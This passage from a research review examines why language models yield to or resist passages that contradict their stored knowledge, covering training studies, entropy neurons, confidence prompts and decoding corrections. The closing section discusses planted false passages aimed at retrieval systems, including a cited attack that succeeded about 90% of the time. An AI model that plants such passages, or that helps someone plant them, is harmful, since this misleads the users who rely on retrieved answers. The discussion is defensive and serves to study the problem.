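The model now shifted towards its stored answers during training for the most common 5% of people, but kept following the passage for the rarest 5%. It could recall some facts about rare people without a passage and still followed passages that contradicted them, so missing knowledge does not fully explain the result for rare people. The researchers also sorted facts into ten groups by prior-answer probability, and the model resisted more in the groups with higher probabilities. Without the errors, it resisted little in any group.

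This is the best available evidence on the first causal question, because the researchers chose which people appeared often in the training text. More repetition makes a model resist more, provided that its training text contained some errors. It is less clear how the errors produce this effect. They could lower the model's general readiness to yield (A in the earlier formula) or raise the effect of knowledge strength (β). Either change could reveal a difference between common and rare people that had been hard to see.

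Kim and colleagues also rescaled the attention heads that contributed most to copying, much as Yu's group had done in Pythia. The table shows how often, in percent, two models gave the stored and supplied answers about common people. Both models had learned from the corpus with common and rare people.

| Training text and answer given | Copying heads off | Half strength | Normal strength | Double strength |
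|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, stored answer | 88 | 42.75 | 19.5 | 9.25 |
| No errors, supplied answer | 7 | 40 | 69.5 | 81.75 |
| 1% errors, stored answer | 100 | 98.25 | 97 | 74.75 |
| 1% errors, supplied answer | 0 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 17.5 |

Switching off the copying heads made the error-free model give its stored answer 88% of the time. The model had already stored the facts, but copying had outweighed them, as the competition view would predict.

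Doubling the heads' strength had a strong effect even in the model trained with errors. It cut that model's odds of giving the stored answer over the supplied one from about 55 to 1 to about 4 to 1, a factor of 13, compared with a factor of only 2.5 in the error-free model. The researchers conclude that the model trained with errors is harder to move by such interventions. Its percentages did change less, but it also started much further from the point where the two answers are equally likely.

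### Later training and larger models

A short period of further training could change how readily a model yielded to contradicting text. After the main training, Kim and colleagues trained models for 500 more steps on text about 1,000 people. The model that had learned to resist yielded more often after training on error-free text, while the model that had learned to yield resisted more after training on text with errors, especially on the facts it was most confident about. These results fit a combination of two views, in which training sets how much the model generally relies on the prompt and knowledge strength determines which facts it gives up first.

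The researchers found a similar sequence in saved versions of Pythia from different points in training. Early versions tended to give the supplied capital and later ones the stored capital, and the shift went further in larger models. Many other things change as a model trains on ordinary text, so this agreement with the small models is only suggestive.

Instruction training reversed the models' preference for the stored answer. The rate at which they gave it fell from 86.8% to 18.3% for Pythia-6.9B and from 55.1% to 21.4% for Olmo-7B, an open model with published training data. These rates depend partly on how a study classifies replies. Kim's group looked for the correct capital in the first 64 tokens, while Fouilhé and colleagues checked only the first ten. Changes within one study are therefore more informative than comparisons between studies.

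### The same training can produce different rules

Controlled training can show that repetition affects behaviour without showing what mechanism the model has learned. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained 75 transformers with 26 million parameters on documents that stated one value for an item several times and then a new value once. Each model had to give the current value. The values differed in every document, so the models could not store them, and the conflict was between two statements in the text rather than between text and memory.

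A model could succeed by choosing either the latest value or the rarest one, because both rules gave the same answer in every training document. The researchers repeated the old value 3 to 16 times and varied how far the last update was from the question. Every model was right at least 99.9% of the time. To find out which rule each model used, they rewrote test documents so that the latest value was also the most common, and recorded how often the edit moved the model in the direction the rarity rule predicts.

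They trained three models for each of 25 settings, changing only the random seed. In 13 settings, the share of documents that moved as the rarity rule predicts differed by more than 0.3 between the models. In one setting, the share was 0.098 for one model and 0.977 for another. Repetition had a much more reliable effect on when a model learned to look up the answer. Models learned this before step 1,000 when the old value appeared 16 times, but only near step 6,000 when it appeared three times.

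Training on the biographies could leave the same kind of ambiguity about which rule a model learns. "Trust memory when confident" and "give the answer with the higher score" would produce the same answer on nearly every training document, so training may not favour either rule. Two models could then resist contradicting text equally often for different reasons, and repetition could have a reliable effect on resistance even if the mechanism differed between models.

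### How entropy neurons change confidence

To answer the second causal question, researchers need a part of the model that controls confidence. One candidate is a small group of neurons in the last feed-forward layer, which *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) called entropy neurons. These neurons make the model's output probabilities more or less spread out but have little effect on which token ranks first.

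Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how they do this. Before a model computes its logits, a step called layer normalisation rescales the final hidden state to a standard size. Leaving out some details, the logit of token t is

z(t) = w(t) · x / S,

where x is the final hidden state, S measures how spread out its entries are, and w(t) holds the output layer's weights for that token. In GPT-2 small, x has 768 entries, and the output layer nearly ignores about a dozen directions in that space. An entropy neuron writes almost entirely in those directions. Its output barely changes w(t) · x for any token, but it increases S, so all the logits shrink by the same factor.

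Suppose London has a logit of 10 and Warsaw 8, and an entropy neuron doubles S. The logits fall to 5 and 4. If these are the only two answers, London is still the more likely one, but its probability drops from 88% to 73% and the entropy rises from 0.37 to 0.58 nats.

Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that had large output weights but whose direct effect on the logits was nearly the same for every token. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful. The researchers also measured the fraction of a neuron's output that lies in directions the output layer ignores.

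They then fixed each neuron at its average value and measured how much the model's prediction error changed, once with S free to change and once with S held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, holding S fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in several families of models, up to Llama 2 7B. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) later confirmed in GPT-2 Medium that switching off three entropy neurons changed entropy much more than prediction error.

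Entropy neurons are also active when a model is repeating text from earlier in the prompt. They lower its confidence that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss if it doesn't. Prompts that contradict the model often set up the same kind of repetition, with a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence. The neurons might therefore help a model resist by making it less likely to copy the false statement.

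### Switching off entropy neurons during a conflict

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in five models in *Context Copying Modulation*. They used the same kind of prompt as in their earlier probing study, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They sorted the replies by whether they matched the model's stored answer, the answer supplied in the prompt, or neither.

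They selected neurons in the last layer whose output lay mostly in the ignored directions and had a similar direct effect on every token. They did not require large weights, because the neurons with these properties in Llama 3 8B had relatively small weights. In Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, they chose 12 of 8,192 neurons, or about 0.15%. The paper's main text gives this as 1.5%, but its appendix has the correct figure.

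The researchers fixed the chosen neurons at their average values and compared the replies with those from the unmodified model. They repeated the test with 100 random sets of other neurons. In Phi-1.5, fixing the entropy neurons changed the category of 1.0% of the replies, a larger share than fixing 99% of the random sets did. The table shows the percentage of replies that changed to the supplied answer.

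| Model | From stored, entropy neurons off | From stored, random neurons off | From neither, entropy neurons off | From neither, random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. The results support this in four of the five models, mainly for replies that originally matched neither the stored answer nor the supplied one. The evidence that the neurons protect stored answers is much weaker. In Phi-1.5, only 0.4% of stored answers changed to the supplied one, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. In Llama 3, GPT-2 and Pythia, the entropy neurons had less effect on stored answers than random neurons did. Only Mistral showed a clear effect in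 the expected direction, and it was small.

Few changes are to be expected from this mechanism because the researchers always took the model's most probable next token, and dividing every logit by the same number cannot change which logit is largest. Any changes must come from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits, or from fixed amounts that some models add to each logit after the rescaling. Either is likely to matter only when the top two tokens are nearly tied.

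The neurons also seem to suppress more than just copying. When the researchers switched them off in Llama 3, 3.1% of the replies that had matched neither answer changed to the stored one, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. A reply that matches neither answer doesn't always mean that the model knew nothing. When asked for the capital of Harney County, Llama 3 answered "Burns", which is the county seat, but the researchers had recorded its stored answer as "Oregon".

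The paper places the overall effect in the top 1% of random results across models, but its own figures put Mistral at the 91st percentile and Pythia at the 92.5th. The effect's size also depends heavily on the value at which the neurons are fixed. Holding Llama 3's entropy neurons near the top of their range changed the category of 99.5% of its replies, compared with 0.5% when they were held at their average. But these neurons would rarely all be near their maximum on every prompt, so this result is weak evidence about their normal role.

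The study did not test whether entropy neurons are more active for well-known facts than for obscure ones, so it can't show that they mediate the effect of knowledge strength. These neurons also seem unlikely to explain why post-training changes a model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their post-trained versions had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, although post-training could still change how active those neurons are.

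### Adding a sentence of confidence or doubt

A simpler way to change a confidence signal is to write it into the model's reasoning. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested nine open reasoning models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families. The models worked through a question and then either answered it or called a tool for help. Just before the reasoning ended, the researchers inserted either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer." Everything before the inserted sentence was the same in both versions. The model could then continue reasoning before it decided whether to answer or call the tool.

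In all 18 combinations of model and question set, the models called the tool more often after the sentence of doubt. The median increase was 20.6 percentage points (range 1.3 to 66.5). Two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, shifted by 53 to 70 points.

However, these changes had little to do with whether a model needed the tool. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a change as appropriate if the model switched to the tool on a question it had got wrong alone, or switched to answering without the tool on a question it had got right alone. The median share of appropriate changes was 42%, about two points better than choosing the questions at random. Most changes were towards the tool, and most models could answer the majority of the questions without it, so models often switched to the tool on questions they would have got right alone.

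The models had some information about their own ability. Without an inserted sentence, they called the tool more often on questions they failed than on ones they got right, by a median of 5.6 points. They made little use of this information when responding to the inserted sentence. Exceptions included Qwen3-4B on one question set, where the share of appropriate changes was 18.8 points above chance. The small advantage for the largest models is partly a result of the method, because a model that follows every inserted sentence changes its behaviour on every available question and can do no better than chance.

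These results show that a statement about confidence can change a model's behaviour without reflecting what the model knows. They do not show how such a statement would affect yielding, since calling a tool is different from accepting a false passage. If a model has read that Poland's capital is London and now favours that answer, doubt about "my answer" could push it back towards Warsaw, so the inserted sentence would need to name the answer it refers to. Even then, the sentence would be part of the prompt's wording, so an effect could support the framing view as easily as the view that confidence determines whether a model yields.

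### A famous entity with an obscure attribute

One experiment that could help separate the three views would vary how well a model knows an entity while matching how well it knows a particular fact about that entity. The model might know Poland very well but have only a weak stored answer for who designed the country's first postage stamp. That question would be paired with one about an obscure entity, such as who the mayor of a small Polish town is, for which the stored answer is equally weak. The two stored answers should have the same prior-answer probability and entropy, and the supplied answers should also start out equally likely. Poland's capital would be the well-known reference fact.

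The researchers would then contradict all three facts using the same wording. The table shows what each view predicts and splits the first view into two versions.

| View | Poland's capital | Poland's stamp designer | Small town's mayor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how familiar the entity is | Resists | Resists | Yields |
| Estimate of how well it knows the fact | Resists | Yields | Yields |
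| Direct competition between answers | Resists | Yields | Yields |
| Instructions and framing | Same rate | Same rate | Same rate |

If the model resisted more on the stamp designer than on the mayor, this would suggest that familiarity with the entity affects resistance separately from the strength of the stored answer. The framing view could still explain this result if the model treated the statement about Poland as a trick question, so researchers should repeat the test under several instructions. Equal resistance on both would count against an estimate based on familiarity, but it could not distinguish an estimate of the particular fact from direct competition.

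None of the studies discussed here has run this experiment. The closest result comes from Fouilhé and colleagues, who tested both capitals and official languages. Across 31 models, the resistance rate averaged 30% for capitals and 58% for languages, although all but the smallest models knew most of the answers in both cases. This is weak evidence against a familiarity signal, because the two rates should be similar if resistance depended only on familiarity with the country. The evidence is weak because the supplied answers were of different kinds, and a language such as Polish is easy to guess from the country's name.

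Invented biographies would allow a cleaner test. In Kim and colleagues' corpora, each biography gives all four facts about a person, so if a person appears often, the model often sees all four facts. A new corpus could mention someone's university often but their birth city rarely. A training run took only four to six hours on one graphics processor, so researchers could repeat it with several random seeds, which Liao and Liang's results suggest is necessary.

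### Moving the signal while keeping the answers fixed

A second experiment could separate an estimate of a particular fact from direct competition. Researchers would first find a direction u in the hidden states that reflects how well the model knows a fact, using questions without contradicting text. Let k be the amount of the hidden state h that lies along u. They would then take an obscure fact, add the false sentence and replace its value of k with that of a famous fact:

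h′ = h + [k(famous) − k(obscure)]u.

Experimenters would give an obscure fact the internal signal of a famous one before the model reaches the supplied answer. They would also do the reverse.

Keeping the candidate answers' logits fixed is difficult. Researchers should fix them on the question without the false sentence, because the logits with that sentence present determine the reply, and fixing those would prevent any signal from having an effect. If the change also makes the model recall the stored answer more strongly, any extra resistance could come from ordinary competition between the stored answer and the false one. Researchers would then have to discard that direction or adjust the change until both answers kept their original logits.

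Suppose the model yields to the contradicting text on the obscure fact 88% of the time. If an internal confidence estimate determines whether the model yields, transferring the famous fact's confidence signal to the obscure fact might lower this rate to 27%, as in the earlier example. If the recalled and copied answers compete, the rate should stay at 88%, because neither recall nor copying has changed. On the framing view, the rate should also stay at 88%, but it should change if researchers altered the model's internal representation of which source to use, as Minder and colleagues did. If transferring the confidence signal also changed that representation, confidence would help determine which source the model uses.

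None of the studies discussed here includes this experiment either. Che and Li exchanged familiarity signals between known and unknown entities, but they measured how often the model declined to answer. Their results suggest that a model may carry the same information in several places, so researchers would need to try the exchange at more than one token and layer before concluding that the signal has no effect.

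## Whether trusting confidence makes answers more accurate

When a model is confident in an answer and resists text that contradicts it, its accuracy improves only if the answer is right and the text is wrong. If the fact has changed since training, or the model learned it wrongly, the model keeps giving a wrong answer. Whether a model should trust its confidence therefore depends on how often its stored answers are right and how often the passages are right.

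### When a model should yield

Let m be the probability that the stored answer is right and r the probability that the passage's answer is right, both judged before comparing them. Suppose the two sources make errors independently and never make the same error. If their answers differ, they cannot both be right, which leaves three possibilities:

- only the passage is right, with probability r(1 − m)
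- only the stored answer is right, with probability m(1 − r)
- both are wrong, with probability (1 − m)(1 − r).

Let r be the chance that the passage is correct and m the chance that the model's own answer is correct. The passage is the better choice when r(1 − m) > m(1 − r), which simplifies to r > m. If 5% of passages are false, the model should prefer the passage whenever its own answer has less than a 95% chance of being correct. If 20% are false, the cutoff drops to 80%.

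For a fact with m = 0.9 and 5% false passages, the three probabilities are 0.095, 0.045 and 0.005, so the passage is right in 66% of the conflicts (0.095 / 0.145). With 20% false passages, it is right in only 29%. The table gives this percentage and the best action for other cases. It assumes that a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains and that declining scores zero, so the model should answer only if one of the answers is more than 50% likely to be right.

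| Share of false passages | m = 0.3 | m = 0.6 | m = 0.9 | m = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93%, yield | 88%, yield | 66%, yield | 16%, resist |
| 20% | 74%, yield | 62%, yield | 29%, resist | 4%, resist |
| 50% | 41%, decline | 29%, decline | 9%, resist | 1%, resist |

When a passage contradicts a very well-known fact, the passage is usually wrong, even if 95% of passages are accurate, so some resistance on famous facts is reasonable. But m is the chance that the stored answer is correct today. A model may recall perfectly who ran a company when its training ended, and its confidence will not fall when that person leaves.

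Real models also make mistakes when they use a source. *BaRe-Mem* allows for this in a formula for models that consult other agents. If κ is the model's accuracy alone, ρ its accuracy with trustworthy advice and δ the accuracy it loses with bad advice, then *BaRe-Mem* (2026) puts the break-even level of trust at

T* = δ / (ρ + δ − κ).

With ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.3, a model that is right 60% of the time alone should consult a source it trusts at 46% or more. For a model that is right 80% of the time alone, the threshold is 67%. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a related result, that no rule based only on the source is best if the source is reliable enough to help on some questions but not on others.

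### Choosing the more probable answer

Wu and colleagues found that models follow a passage less often when they assign a high probability to their prior answer, and based a correction on this finding. The model answers once without the passage and once with it. The correction keeps the answer given without the passage if that answer has the higher average token probability, and otherwise keeps the answer given with the passage.

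Probabilities are distributed very differently with and without a passage, so a second version compares percentiles instead. An answer at the 80th percentile of answers given without passages is chosen over one at the 60th percentile of answers given with passages, even if its raw probability is lower. The table shows Wu and colleagues' results in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, raw probabilities | Accuracy, percentiles | Kept a wrong stored answer, uncorrected | Kept a wrong stored answer, percentiles |
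|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 69.3 | 75.4 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.9 | 59.6 | 70.1 | 2.8 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 64.9 | 2.1 | 18.8 |

The gains are large, and random switching to stored answers does not explain them. Randomly switching GPT-4o to its stored answers, at a rate that kept wrong ones as often as the correction did, gave an accuracy of only 57.5%. But the correction also made every model keep more of its own wrong answers.

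Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often passages are false. The published figures match an average that gives equal weight to questions where only the stored answer is right and questions where only the passage is right. Without correction, GPT-4o was right on 32.7% of the first group and 90.3% of the second. If replies that gave neither answer were split evenly between the groups, the percentile version changed these rates to about 73% and 78%. It would then raise accuracy only if the passage were wrong in more than about 24% of the cases where just one source is right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset contains more errors than ordinary passages do.

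### Using entropy at each token

Other methods intervene while the model is writing. At each token, they compute the model's probabilities without the passage, p₀, and with it, p₁. An early example is the entropy-constrained decoding that Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, tested on models such as Llama 2. For each candidate token, it computes

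−ln p₁(token) − H₀,

where H₀ is the entropy without the passage. This compares how surprising the token is once the passage is present with how uncertain the model was before. If the result falls within a set range, the method treats the token as free of conflict and, with the paper's settings, leaves its probability at p₁. Outside the range, it replaces p₁ with p₁²/p₀ and rescales.

Suppose Warsaw has a probability of 0.9 without the false passage and 0.4 with it, while London goes from 0.1 to 0.6. If both tokens are outside the range, London's score is 0.6²/0.1 = 3.6 and Warsaw's is 0.4²/0.9 = 0.18, so London's probability rises to 0.95. If Warsaw's probability without the passage had been 0.99, London's would rise to 0.996. The method uses entropy to detect a conflict, then always favours the passage, and does so more strongly when the model gave its original answer a higher probability.

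Yuan and colleagues intended this, because they wanted models to replace outdated knowledge. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search questions, the method raised Llama 2 13B's exact-match score from 46.5% to 47.4%. The passages supplied with these questions were generally meant to contain the right answer, so models could score well by following them.

CK-PLUG, which *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) introduced, can favour either source. It first computes the confidence gain,

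CG = H₀ − H₁,

where H₁ is the entropy with the passage. If CG is zero or more, the passage has not made the model less certain, and the method leaves the token alone. If CG is negative, it gives each leading candidate the score

w ln p₀ + (1 − w) ln(p₁/p₀),

and converts the scores back into probabilities. A user can set the weight w, or the method can set it to H₁/(H₀ + H₁).

In the Warsaw example, the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.67 nats, so CG is −0.35 and w is 0.67. Warsaw's probability rises from 40% to 65%, and the model returns to its stored answer. The score can be rewritten as (1 − w) ln p₁ + (2w − 1) ln p₀. Whenever the entropy has risen, w is above one half, so the automatic setting gives the stored distribution extra weight.

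But if the passage makes the model 95% sure of London, the entropy falls to 0.20, CG is positive and the method does nothing. It misses cases where a false passage makes the model confident in a wrong answer, and these may be common. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models became strongly overconfident when all the passages were misleading, and became less accurate even on questions they could answer well without the passages.

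When w was set by hand, Llama 3 8B gave its stored answer to questions with false passages between 9.9% and 71.9% of the time, depending on the setting, compared with 43.5% without the method. These percentages count only replies that gave either the stored answer or the passage's answer. Setting w automatically had a much smaller effect on accuracy with ordinary retrieved passages. Across four models and four tasks scored by accuracy, the changes ranged from −1.4 to 6.4 percentage points, with a median of about one.

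### Why a fixed rule needs a prior

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no such rule can work well everywhere. They score a right answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and declining as 0, and report the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Let π be the share of passages that are right. If a method ignores π, and the cases are otherwise alike, its score is

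S(π) = πS(1) + (1 − π)S(0),

a straight line between its score when every passage is right and its score when every passage is wrong. A system that knows π can switch to whichever rule is best at that point, so its best possible score is never below any of these lines.

They tested this with GRACE, a set of questions about facts in Wikidata. Each question comes in four versions: with the correct facts, with the key fact missing, with that fact replaced by a false one, and with the true and false versions together. The question stays the same, so any change in score must come from the supplied facts. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on two of the four versions.

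| Method | Correct facts | False fact |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt allowing both sources | 55.7 | −19.1 |
| CK-PLUG | 53.3 | −41.3 |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | −61.5 |
| GenRead, which ignores the supplied facts | −6.2 | −6.2 |
| Pham and Tran's system | 57.6 | −4.1 |

AdaCAD increases the supplied text's influence in proportion to how much that text changes the model's probabilities. It scored best when the supplied facts were correct and among the worst when they were false. Linear interpolation between each method's two scores shows that AdaCAD beats the plain prompt only if more than about 79% of the supplied facts are correct.

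The size of a disagreement also does not show which source is right. When the supplied fact was false, AdaCAD's average weight was 0.345 if Llama knew the answer and 0.343 if it had the answer wrong. On the questions Llama knew, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the plain prompt, with which Llama mostly declined to answer. This objection does not apply to confidence in the stored answer, which is evidence about one particular source. It also does not apply to CK-PLUG's entropy weights, as Pham and Tran point out.

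Their own system has the model write down what it knows as short notes, in six separate runs, before it answers. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true, partly from how many runs produced it. The model then states what the supplied text claims and what it knows itself, and a second trained component, the selector, estimates the probability P that each candidate answer is right. For answers taken from the text, the user's estimate of π adjusts this probability:

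logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit 0.25,

where logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)] and 0.25 is the share of fully correct contexts in training. An answer with P = 0.6 rises to 0.93 if the user sets π to 0.75 and falls to 0.33 if π is 0.1. The system answers only if the best candidate is above one half.

The notes contributed most. When the supplied fact was false and Qwen3.5-35B knew the right answer, it gave that answer 8.2% of the time with the plain prompt and 67.0% of the time with the system. Over all four versions, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, while the best existing methods scored 29.4 and 27.5. However, in the tests with different mixtures of true and false facts, the researchers gave the system the true value of π, which someone running a real service would have to estimate.

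### How the methods did in the preregistered test

Pham and Tran developed their system on GRACE, so they also tested it on other data. Before each test, they recorded the system, the comparison methods, the scoring and their hypotheses in a file whose digital fingerprint would reveal later changes. The first test gave mixed results. The second failed, largely because the selector mistook intermediate facts for answers. For the third, they added a new selector in an amendment they wrote before reading any of that test's outputs.

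The third test included 10,942 cases from ClashEval, 89% of them with altered passages. The table shows right minus wrong answers.

| Method | Llama, all | Llama, true passages | Llama, false passages | Qwen, all | Qwen, true passages | Qwen, false passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and Tran's system | −29.1 | 44.8 | −38.6 | −22.5 | 83.2 | −36.1 |
| Plain prompt | −40.2 | 75.3 | −55.0 | −53.9 | 84.6 | −71.7 |
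| Token-probability correction | −55.9 | 76.6 | −72.9 | −47.7 | 87.8 | −65.1 |
| CK-PLUG | −41.3 | 72.2 | −55.9 | not run | not run | not run |
| GenRead | −9.5 | −9.1 | −9.5 | −35.9 | −38.5 | −35.5 |

The correction by token probability scored almost 16 points below the plain prompt with Llama, but 6 points above it with Qwen, on the dataset Wu and colleagues had designed the correction for. Pham and Tran added this correction and CK-PLUG after preregistering their study but before reading any outputs.

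With Llama, the correction may score lower than the plain prompt largely because it declines less often. The plain prompt lets the model decline, and Llama declined on about 20% of the false passages and answered correctly on about 13%. If the correction answered every question, its score of −72.9 would mean it was right on 13.6%, about the same share. The correction also used Wu and colleagues' own prompts, so the two methods differ in more than the correction itself. The earlier gains in accuracy and the new low score are compatible, because the original evaluation excluded questions where both sources were wrong. Even so, the low score is a good reason not to use the correction where wrong answers would do serious harm.

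The new system also has clear limits. With Llama, GenRead beat it by ignoring the passages and declining to answer 62% of the time, which helps its score when 89% of passages are false. The new selector gave its answers an average probability of 0.49, but only 18% were right. The researchers also changed the scoring after seeing results, because the registered version cut off some answers. The change raised the plain prompt's score with Llama from −70.2 to −40.2, which reduced the new system's advantage.

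On questions about housing law, Qwen's stored answers were wrong 60% of the time, and the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the plain prompt. On GRACE questions about organisations, many of which concern facts that change, such as who holds a post or owns a company, the system lost 16 points when the supplied facts were correct, because it sometimes used outdated stored knowledge instead. In such cases m is low, however confident the model is.

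Two other recent methods also don't account for how reliable the source is. *TrustMargin* (2026) scores how compatible the retrieved answer is with the model's memory and how closely the evidence connects that answer to the question, then compares the total with the same threshold in all its main experiments. That threshold implicitly assumes a certain level of passage reliability. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) instead trains the model to rely on its knowledge when the text is wrong. It reports an average improvement of 22.9% over a similar training method on questions the model could already answer. Because the model's stored answers to those questions are correct, the figure doesn't show what happens when a stored answer is out of date. Pham and Tran did not test this method, which needed eight graphics processors and had no released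 model.

### Stated confidence and commitment

Many commercial models do not reveal token probabilities, so a user may have to ask the model to rate its own confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether that rating indicates that an answer is correct. A model answered a question and rated its confidence, but was not told that another decision would follow. Later, it was shown its answer again and could either commit to sending it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know."

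For each confidence measure, Kumaran calculated

gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness.

A confidence measure that predicts the decision only because it tracks correctness should have a gap near zero. In four models on two question sets, ratings on a scale of verbal labels had gaps of 0.05 to 0.26, with a median of 0.13. Probabilities calculated from the answer tokens had a median gap of 0.02. These probabilities also separated right from wrong answers better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the verbal ratings.

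Even ratings that reflected only the truth could produce a gap if the model committed whenever its rating passed a threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted commitment but barely predicted correctness. It might be a separate readiness to commit or an error the model makes consistently, but either way it doesn't help a user tell true answers from false ones. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model later committed.

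These experiments contained no contradicting passages, but they suggest a risk for any rule that has a model keep its own answer when its stated confidence is high. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in a group of answers, only 60% of which are right, and 10% of passages are false. Under the rule, the model would keep its answers because 95% is higher than the passages' 90% accuracy, even though the passage would be right in 78% of the conflicts.

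Token probabilities and repeated sampling reduce this problem but do not remove it. In one of Pham and Tran's examples, the model named John Maynard Smith as Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser in all six runs, but the adviser was Nikolaas Tinbergen. When a model has learned an error this firmly, every measure of its confidence may be high, and only outside evidence can reveal the mistake.

### Planted passages and rare facts

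The threshold r > m assumes that false passages occur by chance. Someone who plants a false passage chooses its subject, so a collection's average reliability is a poor guide to its passages on that subject. Suppose 99% of passages are true, but the only one about a certain small-town mayor is planted. A model with a 30% chance of knowing the relevant fact about the mayor would calculate that the passage is 98.6% likely to be right, and would accept it. If the model had a 99% chance of knowing the fact, the same calculation would give about 50%, which is low enough to justify checking further.

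Models therefore have the least protection against false text about rare facts. They tend to yield more on these facts, and so would a model that followed the threshold perfectly, because it has little stored knowledge to set against the text. Raising its general resistance would make it reject true passages about the same obscure subjects, where it needs them most. Pham and Tran accordingly say that their system is not a defence against targeted planting. With Qwen, the system flagged a conflict in 76.9% of GRACE cases where the supplied fact was false, but such a warning depends on the model having stored knowledge that contradicts the text.

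Plausible errors are also harder to detect. Wu and colleagues found that models followed an altered passage more often when its answer was closer to the correct one. On an obscure subject, a model may have learned too little to detect even a large error.

Adding related documents to the prompt can help somewhat. When Wu and colleagues added four, GPT-4o followed false passages that contradicted a correct stored answer 38% of the time, down from 58%. But Claude Opus also followed true passages less often when its own answer was wrong, 78% of the time, down from 90%. Extra documents protect less if the same person wrote several of them. Pham and Tran cite an earlier attack in which five planted passages per question succeeded about 90% of the time.

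For rare facts, a system needs evidence about the source beyond the model's confidence and the passage's wording. It could check who published the passage and when, whether the publisher has been reliable on similar subjects, and whether independent sources agree. These checks help estimate r for the particular passage, so they are most useful where m is low and the model would otherwise accept almost anything it reads.
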